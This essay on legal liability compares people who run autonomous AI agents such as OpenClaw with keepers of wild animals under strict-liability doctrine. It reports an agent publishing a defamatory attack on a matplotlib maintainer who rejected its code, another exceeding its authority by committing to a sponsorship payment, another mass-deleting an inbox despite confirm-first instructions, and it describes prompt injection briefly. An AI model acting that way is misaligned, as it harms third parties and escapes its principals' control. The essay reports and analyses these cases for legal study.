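# Wild-animal liability as a model for individuals who run autonomous AI agents

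## Personally run AI agents and the question of who pays

Tort law is the part of private law that determines when someone who harms another person must pay compensation. Most of it is based on negligence, which makes defendants liable only if they are proven to have failed to take reasonable care. For example, a driver may keep to the speed limit, watch the road and still hit a pedestrian who steps out between two vans. If nobody can identify a precaution the driver failed to take, the driver owes nothing, however bad the injuries.

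Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, even if one took every reasonable precaution. Common-law courts hold the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable for the injuries it causes. For example, a collector might keep a tiger in a well-designed cage, only for a weld to fail because of a flaw that no inspection could have caught. If the tiger escapes and mauls a neighbor, the collector must still pay. The keeper of a dog or a cow is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that this particular animal was dangerous.

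Since early 2026, many private individuals have run autonomous agents on their own computers. An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal, using tools, without anyone approving each step. When an agent harms a stranger, should the person who set it up and runs it (the operator) pay as a tiger's keeper does, or only on proof of carelessness, as a driver does? Or does the rule for dogs and cows fit better? Establishing whose act it was doesn't help much, because a car's movements are also attributed to its driver, who owes nothing if he was careful. The actuary James Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, regards attribution as settled for agents because they are tools, not legal persons, and the law ascribes what they do to their owners.

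### What a personal agent consists of

The best-known program of this kind is OpenClaw. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built it, and it came out in November 2025 as free, open-source software that runs on the user's own machine.

The core of such an agent is a language model, which can only take in and return text. Many users rent one over the internet from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI; others use an open model. OpenClaw, the program around the model, sends it a goal and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text that specifies a tool and how to use it. The program runs the tool and sends the result back to the model with a request for the next step. This repeats until the job is done. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, gives the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter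 the payment details and book the flight without further human input.

The damage an agent can do depends on its tools. An OpenClaw agent can read and send email, manage a calendar, browse the web, run commands on the computer and post in WhatsApp or Discord. An agent's system access is its ability to act through accounts, files, commands, payments and messages, and the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) observes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has access to its user's whole digital life. Outsiders can also exploit this access, because the model receives emails and web pages as text, just as it receives its owner's requests. A stranger can plant a sentence in an email or web page that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

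A model by itself retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw stores notes in files and feeds them back in later. One of the files, SOUL.md, holds standing instructions in plain English about the agent's character and rules. Both the owner and the agent can edit it. A timer also activates the program at set intervals ("heartbeats") to run scheduled tasks, so an agent may be working when nobody is at the keyboard.

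OpenClaw spread very fast. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, users give stars to projects they like. OpenClaw collected 80,000 stars within days in late January 2026 and more than 260,000 by March, according to Li. By October it had over 390,000, according to ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a site that follows the project. In *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, a post on GitHub's own blog, Cochran (2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) reports 4.7 million downloads in a single week, though its title counts them as people. Neither stars nor downloads show how many agents are running.

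Public excitement had faded by October, but large companies were building similar functions into their own products. Hermes, a rival open-source agent, had gone from about 6,000 GitHub stars to 243,000 in six months, according to ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026).

### The MJ Rathbun incident

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. On February 10, 2026, an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to the project from the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. The claimed speed gain was roughly 36%, according to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*. Shambaugh rejected the change. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to stand behind any new code, and the maintainers had set the task aside for beginners.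 He had spent longer writing up the task than he would have needed to make the fix himself.

The agent then published an attack on Shambaugh, some 30 to 40 minutes after its request was closed, according to the timeline in Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a machine-compiled page. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four blog posts on the incident, that the attack drew on his contribution history and personal information from the web. In about 1,100 words, it accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, attributed the rejection to insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. The agent also linked to the attack in a comment under the closed request. Willison (2026) reproduces the comment in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent later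 posted an apology and continued submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh thinks the attack mostly failed against him. He knew what he was dealing with and could spend hours drafting a reply that same day. Even so, about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog.

The operator got in touch anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. According to the statement, which Shambaugh quotes at length, the operator had told the agent to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes, to schedule its own recurring tasks, and to blog often about its work. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with its own accounts. The operator switched among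 models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator supervised it day to day with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator only told the agent to act more professionally.

The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it before it was published. One line of the denial is printed as "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it appears in a list of things the operator says they did not do, so a "not" is presumably missing. The operator also gave a conditional apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

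The code request, the closure, the attack and the later apology all happened in public, and the activity log is public too. Shambaugh used the log to show that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. A person doesn't keep that up at a keyboard, and the research and long posts came faster than a human could have produced them. So software very probably wrote and posted the text.

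The public log doesn't show whether anyone asked the agent to do this. Willison finds it believable that an OpenClaw agent would do it unprompted, but points out that a person could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control. The accounts of the private instructions, light supervision, virtual machine and rotation of models all depend on the word of an anonymous operator, as does the authenticity of the SOUL.md file the operator released. The agent had published a matching copy on its blog, without the last few lines, but the operator could also post there, so the match is weak evidence.

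If the file is genuine, it is fairly mild. It contains the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!", and a rule against being an asshole, but nothing about attacking anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" was added. The agent may have written it, since the default SOUL.md includes an invitation for the agent to revise it over time. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. These are his own estimates, and he was the target, but he gives the evidence against the explanation he favors as well as the evidence for it.

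For a negligence claim nearly everything would turn on the private facts. Did the operator write the combative lines? Did they see a draft? Any records that could answer this are presumably on the operator's machine or with the companies whose models they rented. Under strict liability Shambaugh would have to show only whose agent it was and that it did the harm. I would not make too much of the contrast here, though

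The operator took little care, even by their own account. They gave an agent a public blog, told it to answer people without asking them first, and left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh describes one version of events as negligence or apathy. This looks more like ordinary negligence than like keeping a tiger in a well-made cage, where the owner is liable despite taking care.

### Two smaller cases

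Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. At first it sent him a daily news digest. Then he gave it access to iMessage, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd blamed the software, which he called half-baked. A court would find less evidence of carelessness here than with MJ Rathbun, unless giving a new program access to one's messages is itself careless.

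In the other case, which Yao takes from a *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had authorized the agent to seek access to the event, but not to buy a sponsorship, and he couldn't pay. The organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

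Yao argues that negligence law handles cases like these poorly because it holds people liable only for harm they could have foreseen. A user can't predict which steps an agent will take, and a developer (the company or project that trained the model or built the agent software) can't predict which error a model will make. One reply is that they need only foresee that agents go wrong in this general way. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but thinks it doesn't settle how to divide the fault between user and developer.

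Nobody in these three incidents suffered a bodily injury, and nothing tangible broke. That is awkward for a comparison with tigers.

### Why a private operator is not a small company

If a company had run MJ Rathbun, it would have had a registered address, some assets, probably an insurer, and perhaps an employee assigned to monitor the agent. A private operator may have none of these.

The most obvious difference is money. Heyneman could not raise 24,000 francs, and an agent with access to payments or other people's files could do much more damage than that. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if they are too poor or uninsured to pay the damages a court would award. A victim would recover very little from such a defendant under either strict liability or negligence.

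Insurance could fill the gap, but Li reports that insurers have not settled how to price the risk. Agents leave little record of what they did and why, and the same instructions can produce different behavior on different occasions. Li has in mind policies for cyber losses, professional errors and general liability, which businesses buy but most people running an agent on a laptop probably don't.

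People who run agents also differ in their skill at securing them. James Wilson, a technology editor interviewed by Krebs on Security, won't run these agents without a virtual machine, an isolated network and strict firewall rules, but thinks a lot of people just start them up on their laptops. According to ClawBeat, over 135,000 OpenClaw installations are open to attack from the internet. Even an expert can lose control of an agent. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had told her agent to confirm before acting, but it began mass-deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

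It is unclear what reasonable care would require. Dania Durnas, a writer at the security firm Aikido whom Shambaugh quotes, says the first step in running OpenClaw safely is "Don't use it", because an agent without its dangerous powers is just a more complicated chatbot. The project's defaults have since become somewhat safer. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that version 2.0, released in September 2026, made installation simpler. According to ClawBeat, it also runs agents in isolation from the rest of the computer. Simpler installation presumably brings in less skilled operators. Isolation protects the operator's own files, but it would not have protected Shambaugh if the operator's account is true, because MJ Rathbun was already running in isolation when it attacked him.

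Finally, the victim may not be able to find the operator. Anyone can run OpenClaw at home without registering, and Moltbook, a discussion forum for agents, requires only an unverified X account. No company can switch all these agents off, and Shambaugh considers it impossible in practice to find out whose computer a given agent is running on. He has called for rules on operator liability and a way to trace agents to their owners. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward voluntarily but anonymously, so under either rule Shambaugh would still have had to identify the operator before suing.

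## The wild-animal rule and its leading cases

Someone who sues under the wild-animal rule still has to prove most of what any injured person has to prove, including whose animal it was. The rule only spares them from proving that the keeper was careless. Judges built it up over more than a century, and the wording varies from country to country, but it comes down to five elements:

1. The defendant was the animal's keeper, usually its owner or possessor.
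2. The animal belonged to a kind that the law treats as wild.
3. The claimant suffered a harm that the rule covers, mainly bodily injury or damage to property.
4. The animal caused that harm.
5. The keeper has no defense, for example that the claimant knowingly accepted the risk.

Liability does not depend on the keeper's precautions or the individual animal's temperament. The keeper of a tiger that has been gentle for ten years is liable on the same terms as the keeper of a savage one.

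The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024), a standard jury instruction, is one of the shortest official versions of the rule. It requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant owned, kept or controlled the animal, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the animal was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Under the instruction, keepers are responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals". The text has a blank for the type of animal, but no element requires the jury to decide whether that type is wild. The Council notes that California courts have apparently not settled whether the judge or the jury decides this.

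### How English judges built the rule

*May v Burdett* (1846), the earliest of the four leading English cases, concerned a pet monkey that had bitten a woman. She alleged that its owner knew it was inclined to bite, but not that he had kept it carelessly. The owner argued that she had no case without an allegation of carelessness.

The judges disagreed. They held that the owner's wrong was keeping the monkey at all once he knew it was dangerous, however well he guarded it. A Massachusetts court quoted their reasoning six years later in *Popplewell v. Pierce*: "The negligence is in keeping such animal after notice." The judges also found that hardly any of the older precedents mentioned carelessness. They thought there might be a defense if the claimant had willfully brought the injury on herself after a warning.

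Under *May*, a plaintiff did not have to prove that the keeper was careless, but still had to prove that the keeper knew the animal was dangerous. This reasoning treats a monkey known to bite the same as a dog known to bite. To create a separate rule for wild animals, a court had to presume from the kind of animal that its keeper knew of the danger.

*Filburn v People's Palace and Aquarium Co* (1890) contains the classic statement of that step. An elephant exhibited by the company had attacked the plaintiff, and the company had to pay. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that "people must not be wiser than the experience of mankind," and the Court of Appeal later quoted his explanation at length in *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940). He explained that if experience shows a class of animals to be dangerous, anyone who keeps one takes the risk of whatever damage it does, even though people can tame individual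 members. If experience shows the class to be harmless, anyone may safely keep one unless he knows that this particular animal is likely to do mischief.

So showing that its elephant had always been docile would not have helped the company. If a court decided that agents as a class are dangerous, the same reasoning would make an operator's own tests and months of clean logs irrelevant. But the court would have much less experience to draw on, because people have known elephants for thousands of years and OpenClaw for about one year.

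Courts in different places also treated elephants differently. A court in Upper Burma under British rule declined to follow *Filburn*. Elephants were ordinary working animals there, and the court thought their wide use made it manifestly unjust to hold an owner liable without proof of negligence or of a known vice. The care it expected of owners would vary with the class of animal and the individual animal's disposition.

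*McQuaker* shows what can happen to a victim when the animal is classed as harmless. A camel in the defendant's zoo bit a visitor's hand and seriously injured it. The visitor argued that camels are wild animals. Failing that, he argued that a zoo owner must know camels bite, and that the wire-netting fence was too flimsy.

He lost on every point, though the judges expressed their sympathy. One defense witness had worked with transport camels for years. Another had looked after camels at the London Zoo, behind railings that visitors could easily put their hands through, and had never known one to bite. The judges concluded that no camel lives wild anywhere, so the camel counted as a domestic animal in every country, including England. There was no evidence that the owner knew that this camel, or camels generally, tended to bite. The complaint about the fence also failed, because an owner who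 doesn't expect a bite has no duty to build a better fence.

The case settled that the judge decides how to classify an animal, and that the classification covers the whole species. Lord Justice Clauson explained that the witnesses were helping the judge with the ordinary course of nature, which the law supposes he already knows, and were not really giving evidence on a disputed fact.

The judges were wrong about the zoology, because wild two-humped camels live in the Gobi Desert, in China and Mongolia. Knowing this might not have changed the result, since zoologists now class them as a separate species. But three appeal judges made this mistake even with the help of expert witnesses, and a ruling on what AI agents are like as a class would be at least as open to error. It might also soon be out of date, since new models come out every few months.

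The elephants in *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957) were tame. *Behrens And Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd*, a summary for law students, gives the facts. A married couple, 30 and 36 inches tall, were an attraction in a booth at the funfair next to the circus. Several times a day, six Burmese elephants walked past the booth with their trainer and grooms on their way to and from the ring. The couple's manager kept a small dog in the pay box, against the circus's rules. One day the dog ran out, barking and snapping at an elephant. The elephant chased it and some of the others followed. None of them directly attacked anyone, but the booth came down and seriously injured the wife.

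Another student summary, Casebriefs' *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus, Ltd*, gives the rule as strict liability for a wild animal that is out of its owner's control, even if it is tame. The circus had to pay even though the harm had not come from a savage disposition, a third party had wrongly brought in the dog, and the couple knew that elephants passed their booth. The subject headings of the official law report, ICLR's *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), show that these points were also in dispute. The husband recovered the earnings he lost while his wife couldn't work, because the judge thought it reasonable for him not to work without her.

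The dog is the closest thing in these cases to a prompt injection. Someone other than the keeper brought it, and the elephant reacted in a way nobody had ordered. If a court followed *Behrens* for agents, an operator whose agent obeyed a sentence hidden in an email would have to pay the person the agent harmed, even though a stranger wrote the sentence. The comparison is imperfect because the manager was only careless with his dog, whereas someone who plants an instruction wants the agent to carry it out. A court might reasonably hold the attacker alone responsible for that harm.

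### The American versions

American tort law is mostly state law, and state courts don't always agree. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and law professors, publishes summaries of it called Restatements. A Restatement isn't binding by itself, but judges often cite it and sometimes adopt a section as state law. The second and third Restatements of tort law both cover wild animals.

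Under section 506 of the Restatement (Second), an animal is wild unless people by custom devote it to the service of mankind when and where it is kept. The test is local, so an elephant could be domestic in colonial Burma and wild in London. The English judges in 1940 instead considered camels all over the world. Read literally, section 506 would also make almost any AI agent domestic, because serving people is the only reason anyone builds one. One could answer that people have used agents for only a year or so, which is too short for a custom to form.

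Section 507 sets out the strict liability rule and limits it to injuries that result from a dangerous propensity that is characteristic of such an animal, or that the possessor has reason to know about, according to Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), the introduction to that state's jury instructions on the subject. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (2009), by the law professor Kenneth Simons, quotes the official illustration. If a tame bear mauls someone on the highway, its keeper is liable however careful he was. If the bear escapes and goes to sleep on the road, and a careful driver runs into it in the dark, the keeper is liable only if he was negligent.

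Section 22 of the Restatement (Third), reprinted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely, unless restrained, to cause personal injury. A hamster-sized creature from the rainforest may be undomesticated, but it isn't wild in this sense. Simons calls this new definition more sensible and less awkward. The section makes owners liable as well as possessors.

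The words "personal injury" are a serious obstacle to applying section 22 to AI agents. An agent that can only send email, edit files and spend money is unlikely to injure anyone physically, so it would not meet the definition, whatever other harm it had done. One that controlled a car or a medical device might qualify. Covering the typical OpenClaw installation would require rewriting the definition, which is a bigger step than extending the rule to a new species.

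Most American courts that have faced the question impose strict liability. In *Baugh v. Beatty* (1949), a California case about a circus chimpanzee that bit a child, the trial judge had instructed the jury about owners who know their animal is dangerous. The appeal court thought the instruction unnecessary. According to the opinion, as quoted by the Judicial Council of California, the law presumes a wild animal to be vicious, and the owner is "an insurer against the acts of the animal" unless the victim consciously does something to cause the injury. Negligence is "not in the case". California courts list lions, tigers, bears, elephants, wolves and monkeys among the animals that have led to strict liability.

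West Virginia's highest court rejected strict liability in *Vaughan v. Miller Bros. "101" Ranch Wild West Show* (1930). An ape in the show had bitten a visitor, and the court required proof that the owner was negligent. This is a minority view, but it shows that a common-law court can handle wild animals without a special rule. It can require far more care from the keeper of an ape than from the keeper of a dog, and hold the keeper liable only if he fails to take that care.

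The defenses vary more than the rule does. In Illinois, a keeper can argue that the claimant trespassed, accepted the risk or provoked the animal, or that the law required the keeper to keep or transport it. Under the Restatement (Third), a careless claimant usually recovers less money instead of none. Simons points out that strict liability does not protect people who approach an animal to get some benefit from it. This exception could matter for people who choose to do business with an agent, such as the Swiss businessman who negotiated with Heyneman's, at least if they know they are dealing with an AI agent.

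### England's Animals Act

Parliament replaced the common-law rule for England and Wales with the *Animals Act 1971*. When the Lord Chancellor introduced an earlier version of the bill, he listed problems with the old classes (Hansard, 1969). Most rabbits and pigeons in Britain lived in the wild but weren't dangerous, while camels and bulls counted as domesticated and therefore as not dangerous. It was also unclear how far a court should consider an animal's condition abroad, and whether a danger to property was enough to make an animal count as dangerous.

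Section 2(1) of the Act makes any keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for damage it causes, subject to a few defenses. Section 6(2) defines a dangerous species as one that is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and whose fully grown animals normally either are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or are such that any damage they do cause is likely to be severe.

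The reference to the British Islands replaces the worldwide test of 1940. An English court therefore classed the camel as a dangerous species in 1980, in a claim by the actress Dorothy Tutin, who had fallen from one during a race.

The alternative based on severity covers animals like the elephant, which may seldom hurt anyone but weighs several tons. Oxford University Press's *Animals*, an additional chapter to a tort textbook, explains that a keeper would be liable for damage his elephant caused merely by slipping or stumbling. The damage need not be of the kind that makes the species dangerous, so the sleeping bear's keeper might well be liable in England. Someone who became mentally ill after a cobra suddenly appeared could also claim.

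The severity test doesn't suit agents well, though it may seem to, since they usually do no harm but might do a great deal. The test is how bad the damage is likely to be if any occurs. An elephant that falls on something nearly always does serious damage. When a personal agent goes wrong, the result is more often like Boyd's 500 unwanted messages, and a ruinous payment is presumably rare. Such an agent fails the test, however bad its worst mistake could be. An agent that only transfers large sums might pass, even if it runs on the same model. A court would therefore have to look at the agent's system access, which has no real counterpart in a test about species.

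The 1969 bill covered undomesticated species that were likely to cause "damage", which Parliament later changed to "severe damage". Under the earlier, broader wording, an agent that regularly caused small losses could have counted as dangerous.

### The German distinction between pleasure and livelihood

In German law, an animal keeper's liability depends partly on why he keeps the animal. Section 833 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* makes the keeper of any animal liable if it kills or injures a person or damages property. This is broader than the English rule because it covers a pet dog that has never bitten anyone. The section's second sentence, which the legislature added in 1908, gives a defense to the keeper of a domestic animal that serves his occupation, economic activity or subsistence. He escapes liability if he proves that he supervised the animal with reasonable care, or that the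 damage would have happened even with such care.

German lawyers distinguish useful animals from luxury animals, whose keepers have no due-care defense. Lifescape Project's *Rewilding in Germany* (2026), a legal guide for people who reintroduce animals to the wild, counts farm animals, working horses and guide dogs as useful. Luxury animals include household pets, hobby horses and wild animals kept for profit, such as red deer in a commercial park, so a private zoo has no due-care defense for its lions.

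Even farmers find the defense hard to use. The Federal Court of Justice considered it in a 2009 judgment reprinted by DGUV (2009), the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers. Five young cattle had broken out of a paddock, and one collided with a car on a nearby road. The driver claimed about 5,400 euros, but a lower court had rejected the claim because an expert thought a panicking animal would have gone through even a perfect fence.

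The Federal Court sent the case back. The same expert had explained that cattle with enough room usually run until they calm down, and this paddock was very small. The lower court should therefore have asked whether a careful farmer would have kept the herd there for a week. It should also have asked whether the farmer could have prevented the accident by calling the police as soon as the cattle got out.

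An operator with a defense like this would have to show more than a well-configured virtual machine. A court could ask whether the operator was careful in giving the agent that job, and how quickly the operator stopped the agent once something went wrong. MJ Rathbun's operator would have trouble with the second question, because he or she left the agent running for six days after the attack.

The defense covers only domestic animals, so German courts have had to decide whether camels qualify. In *Tierhalterhaftung gem. § 833 BGB*, Schippers discusses a 2018 judgment of the Stuttgart appeal court. Barking dogs had startled two camels during a ride at a camel farm, and a rider fell and suffered serious head injuries. The court denied the farm's owner the defense because people in Germany don't regard camels as domestic animals, even if people elsewhere do. He would have lost anyway because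 he was leading both camels alone. The court accepted that public views can change as an animal becomes common, and said they had done so for the guinea pig.

Section 833 doesn't apply to software, but a legislature could copy its structure. Hobbyists would then be strictly liable for any harm of the relevant kind that their agents caused. People who run agents for a living could avoid liability by proving that they had been careful, but only if the law treated agents like domestic animals. If it classed agents as non-domestic, as the Stuttgart court classed camels, professionals would be strictly liable too.

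The Federal Court defended the 1908 exception on the ground that farmers and other commercial keepers depend on their animals. One argument for treating hobbyists more strictly is that they can switch their agents off without losing any income. But the legislature originally wanted to protect small farmers and tradespeople, who often had gaps in their insurance. The people who run agents without insurance are probably hobbyists, so the same purpose would be a reason to give them the defense. Schippers reports another objection, that commercial keepers usually have better control of their animals and can pass on the costs more easily than private keepers can.

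The Federal Court conceded that insurance for animal keepers is now common and that many scholars want to abolish the exception. It upheld the distinction only because it wasn't arbitrary, which is a much lower standard than being a good rule. The distinction looks even worse when applied to AI agents.

The burden of proof may be more worth borrowing. If the law presumed carelessness, it would be up to the operator to produce the private records that a victim like Shambaugh can't see, and careful operators could still clear themselves. The rule could apply to both hobbyists and professionals.

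A split by purpose would also be awkward to apply. One OpenClaw agent may both send its owner's invoices and text the owner's family. For animals with two uses, German courts ask what the keeper generally has them for, not what the animal was doing when it caused the damage. A horse's general purpose is usually clear from how it spends its days. Heyneman's agent was looking for a speaking slot and meetings at Davos, and it isn't obvious whether that was work or ambition. An operator could also change an agent's general purpose in a minute by editing a text file, and after an accident would have good reason to claim it had always been for work.

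## Why keepers pay even when they were careful

The judges in *May v Burdett* thought that a keeper did wrong simply by keeping an animal he knew to be dangerous. That doesn't explain why someone who may lawfully keep a tiger, and guards it well, should pay for what it does. The Restatement (Second) hardly improves on this explanation. Its drafters said the keeper pays because he has created a danger that isn't normal in the locality, but according to Simons, that mostly restates the rule.

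Simons finds six better reasons in the commentary to the Restatement (Third). Two concern incentives. Strict liability may make people more careful and may make them do dangerous things less often. The other four concern fairness. A keeper exposes his neighbors to a risk they don't impose on him (nonreciprocal risk), and he enjoys a benefit they don't share (nonreciprocal benefit). His activity is the only real cause of the harm (exclusive causation), and the community feels he ought to pay. Simons accepts all of these except exclusive causation.

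The drafters rejected a seventh reason, loss spreading, and Simons agrees. A manufacturer that pays for injuries can raise its prices, so everyone who benefits from the product shares the cost. The keeper of a dangerous animal normally has no commercial relationship with the people it might hurt, and someone who runs an agent at home has no prices to raise.

### Precautions that a court cannot check

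Strict liability doesn't ordinarily give people more reason to take reasonable care than negligence does. If a $10 lock would prevent $100 of harm on average, an owner who fears a negligence claim buys it so that no court can call him careless, and a strictly liable owner buys it because he would otherwise pay the $100. Strict liability does give more reason to take care when carelessness is hard to prove. Simons gives the example of blasting, where the explosion may destroy the evidence that someone used too large a charge.

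The Restatement (Third) treats this argument as weak because courts already have *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. Simons agrees. If missing evidence is the problem, a court can relax or reverse the burden of proof. Strict liability goes much further by stopping the defendant from offering any evidence of care.

In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, extends the argument by pointing out that courts overlook many precautions even in accidents that involve no explosion. When a hunter shoots at a distant deer and hits a hiker, only he knows that he had seen hikers earlier that day. A court can't tell how often a driver checked the mirrors. It may never have heard of a new safety test, or may know too little to say which route was safest. Negligence gives people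 no reason to take precautions that no court will examine. Under strict liability, the court only has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was.

Agents seem unlike dynamite in this respect, because running one creates evidence rather than destroying it. The public activity log was enough for Shambaugh to show that software had very probably written the attack on him. A complete private log could give a court far more information than it usually has about a driver, including every instruction from the operator, every email and web page the agent read, and every command it issued.

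Even so, logs only partly solve the problem, because the operator normally controls them and can edit them, delete them or never keep them. A presumption of carelessness, like the one German farmers face, would at least give operators a reason to keep them.

Even a complete log would leave gaps. It might record that a draft appeared on the operator's screen at two in the morning, but not whether anyone read it. It also wouldn't show what the operator should have done, such as whether a different model, narrower permissions, or a second agent checking the first would have worked better. Running the agent again may not settle this, because the same instructions can produce different behavior each time. *Res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself, doesn't help much either. It suits accidents that seldom happen without carelessness, but agents can go wrong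 even when the operator has taken precautions. Summer Yue, for example, lost control of her agent after telling it to confirm before acting.

The care argument supports strict liability for agents, but mainly because nobody yet knows how to operate one carefully. That reason should weaken as standard practices develop.

### How many runs are worth it

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) makes the argument about activity levels. Under negligence, someone who takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so he has no reason to consider them when he decides how often to do the dangerous thing, and he will do it too often. Shavell's example is a careful motorist who goes for a drive on a whim, though every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk.

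Suppose an operator has five jobs for an agent, worth $12, $9, $6, $4 and $2, and each takes one run. Without precautions, a run causes expected harm of $10 to strangers (the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost). Precautions are clearly worthwhile because they cost $1 a run and cut the expected harm by $6, to $4. A careful run then costs society $5, which is $1 for precautions plus $4 in remaining expected harm.

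| Run | Value to the operator | Operator's gain under negligence | Gain or loss to society | Does it happen under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $11 | +$7 | Yes |
| 2 | $9 | $8 | +$4 | Yes |
| 3 | $6 | $5 | +$1 | Yes |
| 4 | $4 | $3 | −$1 | No |
| 5 | $2 | $1 | −$3 | No |

Under negligence, the operator takes the precautions because a careless run would expose him to $10 of expected damages. A careful run costs him only $1, so he profits from all five. He gains $28 and strangers lose $20, for a net gain to society of $8. Under strict liability, he also pays for the $4 of harm that each run still causes despite the precautions. Each run then costs him $5, the same as it costs society, so he stops after the third. The net gain rises to $12.

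With no liability, he would skip the precautions and run the agent five times, and society would lose $17. In this example, a negligence rule provides most of the improvement, and strict liability adds the last $4.

A court could reach the same result under negligence if it were willing to call the fourth run careless, but it would have to know what the run was worth to the operator. Shavell doubts that courts can decide how many miles a person ought to drive. Deciding how often someone's agent ought to check the news is no easier, since a log shows how many runs there were but not which were worth the risk.

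The argument fits agents better than tigers. People mostly either keep a tiger or don't, and the Restatement's drafters thought it oversimplified to say that strict liability prompts owners to consider getting rid of the animal. Shavell notes in his 2018 article that liability can change behavior more when people choose how much of something to do. An agent's operator can schedule fewer heartbeats or drop trivial jobs, of which there are presumably many because a run is so cheap.

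But the operator needs some idea of the expected harm, and few hobbyists could say whether it is $4 a run or four cents. The operator also needs enough money or insurance for the threat of damages to matter.

People who know they will be compensated have less reason to limit their own exposure to a risk. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. He prefers strict liability where the injurer is doing something distinctive and the victims are going about their normal lives, and he thinks this helps to explain the rule for wild animals. Shambaugh fits this description of a victim, since he was reviewing code as usual.

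In 2018 Shavell added that victims who risk physical injury will look after themselves whatever the liability rule. He conceded that this doesn't hold when only their property is at risk. Personal agents mostly threaten money, data and reputations, so a business that takes orders from strangers' agents may check them less carefully if the operators must cover every loss.

Some agents also do unpaid work for others, as MJ Rathbun was supposed to. Shavell discusses a blasting firm that causes $5,000 of harm per job but brings its neighbors $1,000 of benefits. Ideally it would pay $4,000. Under strict liability it pays the full $5,000, while under negligence it pays nothing if it was careful. Shavell's solution is strict liability plus a $1,000 subsidy, but nobody seems likely to subsidize hobbyists' agents. Without a subsidy, the better rule depends on how large the benefits are compared with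 the harm.

### Risks that run one way

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the law professor George Fletcher argued that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from harm. On his view, if you expose me to a risk greater in degree and different in kind from any I impose on you, and it injures me, you owe me compensation. He wanted judges to decide this without weighing how useful your activity is. I can't necessarily make you stop, but the money makes up for my smaller share of security.

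Aircraft are Fletcher's clearest example. A plane endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no danger to it, so its owner should be strictly liable if it crashes on them. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so anyone suing over a mid-air collision should have to prove negligence. Most people have pets, children or friends who create some risk for the neighbors, and Fletcher thinks these risks roughly cancel out, whereas a wild animal adds a risk that the neighbors don't impose in return.

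Fletcher allows excuses, including unavoidable ignorance. In one Utah case, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The court denied liability because nobody could have anticipated this. MJ Rathbun's operator might have offered a similar excuse in February 2026, when few people expected an agent to research a stranger and attack him in public, but an operator who has since read about the case can't.

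The operator clearly exposed Shambaugh to a risk he could hardly have imposed in return, since he didn't know the operator's name. But Fletcher also expects people to put up with the ordinary background risks of living among others, which probably include a few unwanted messages from a neighbor's agent. Fletcher's argument is much stronger for an agent with access to payments or a public blog.

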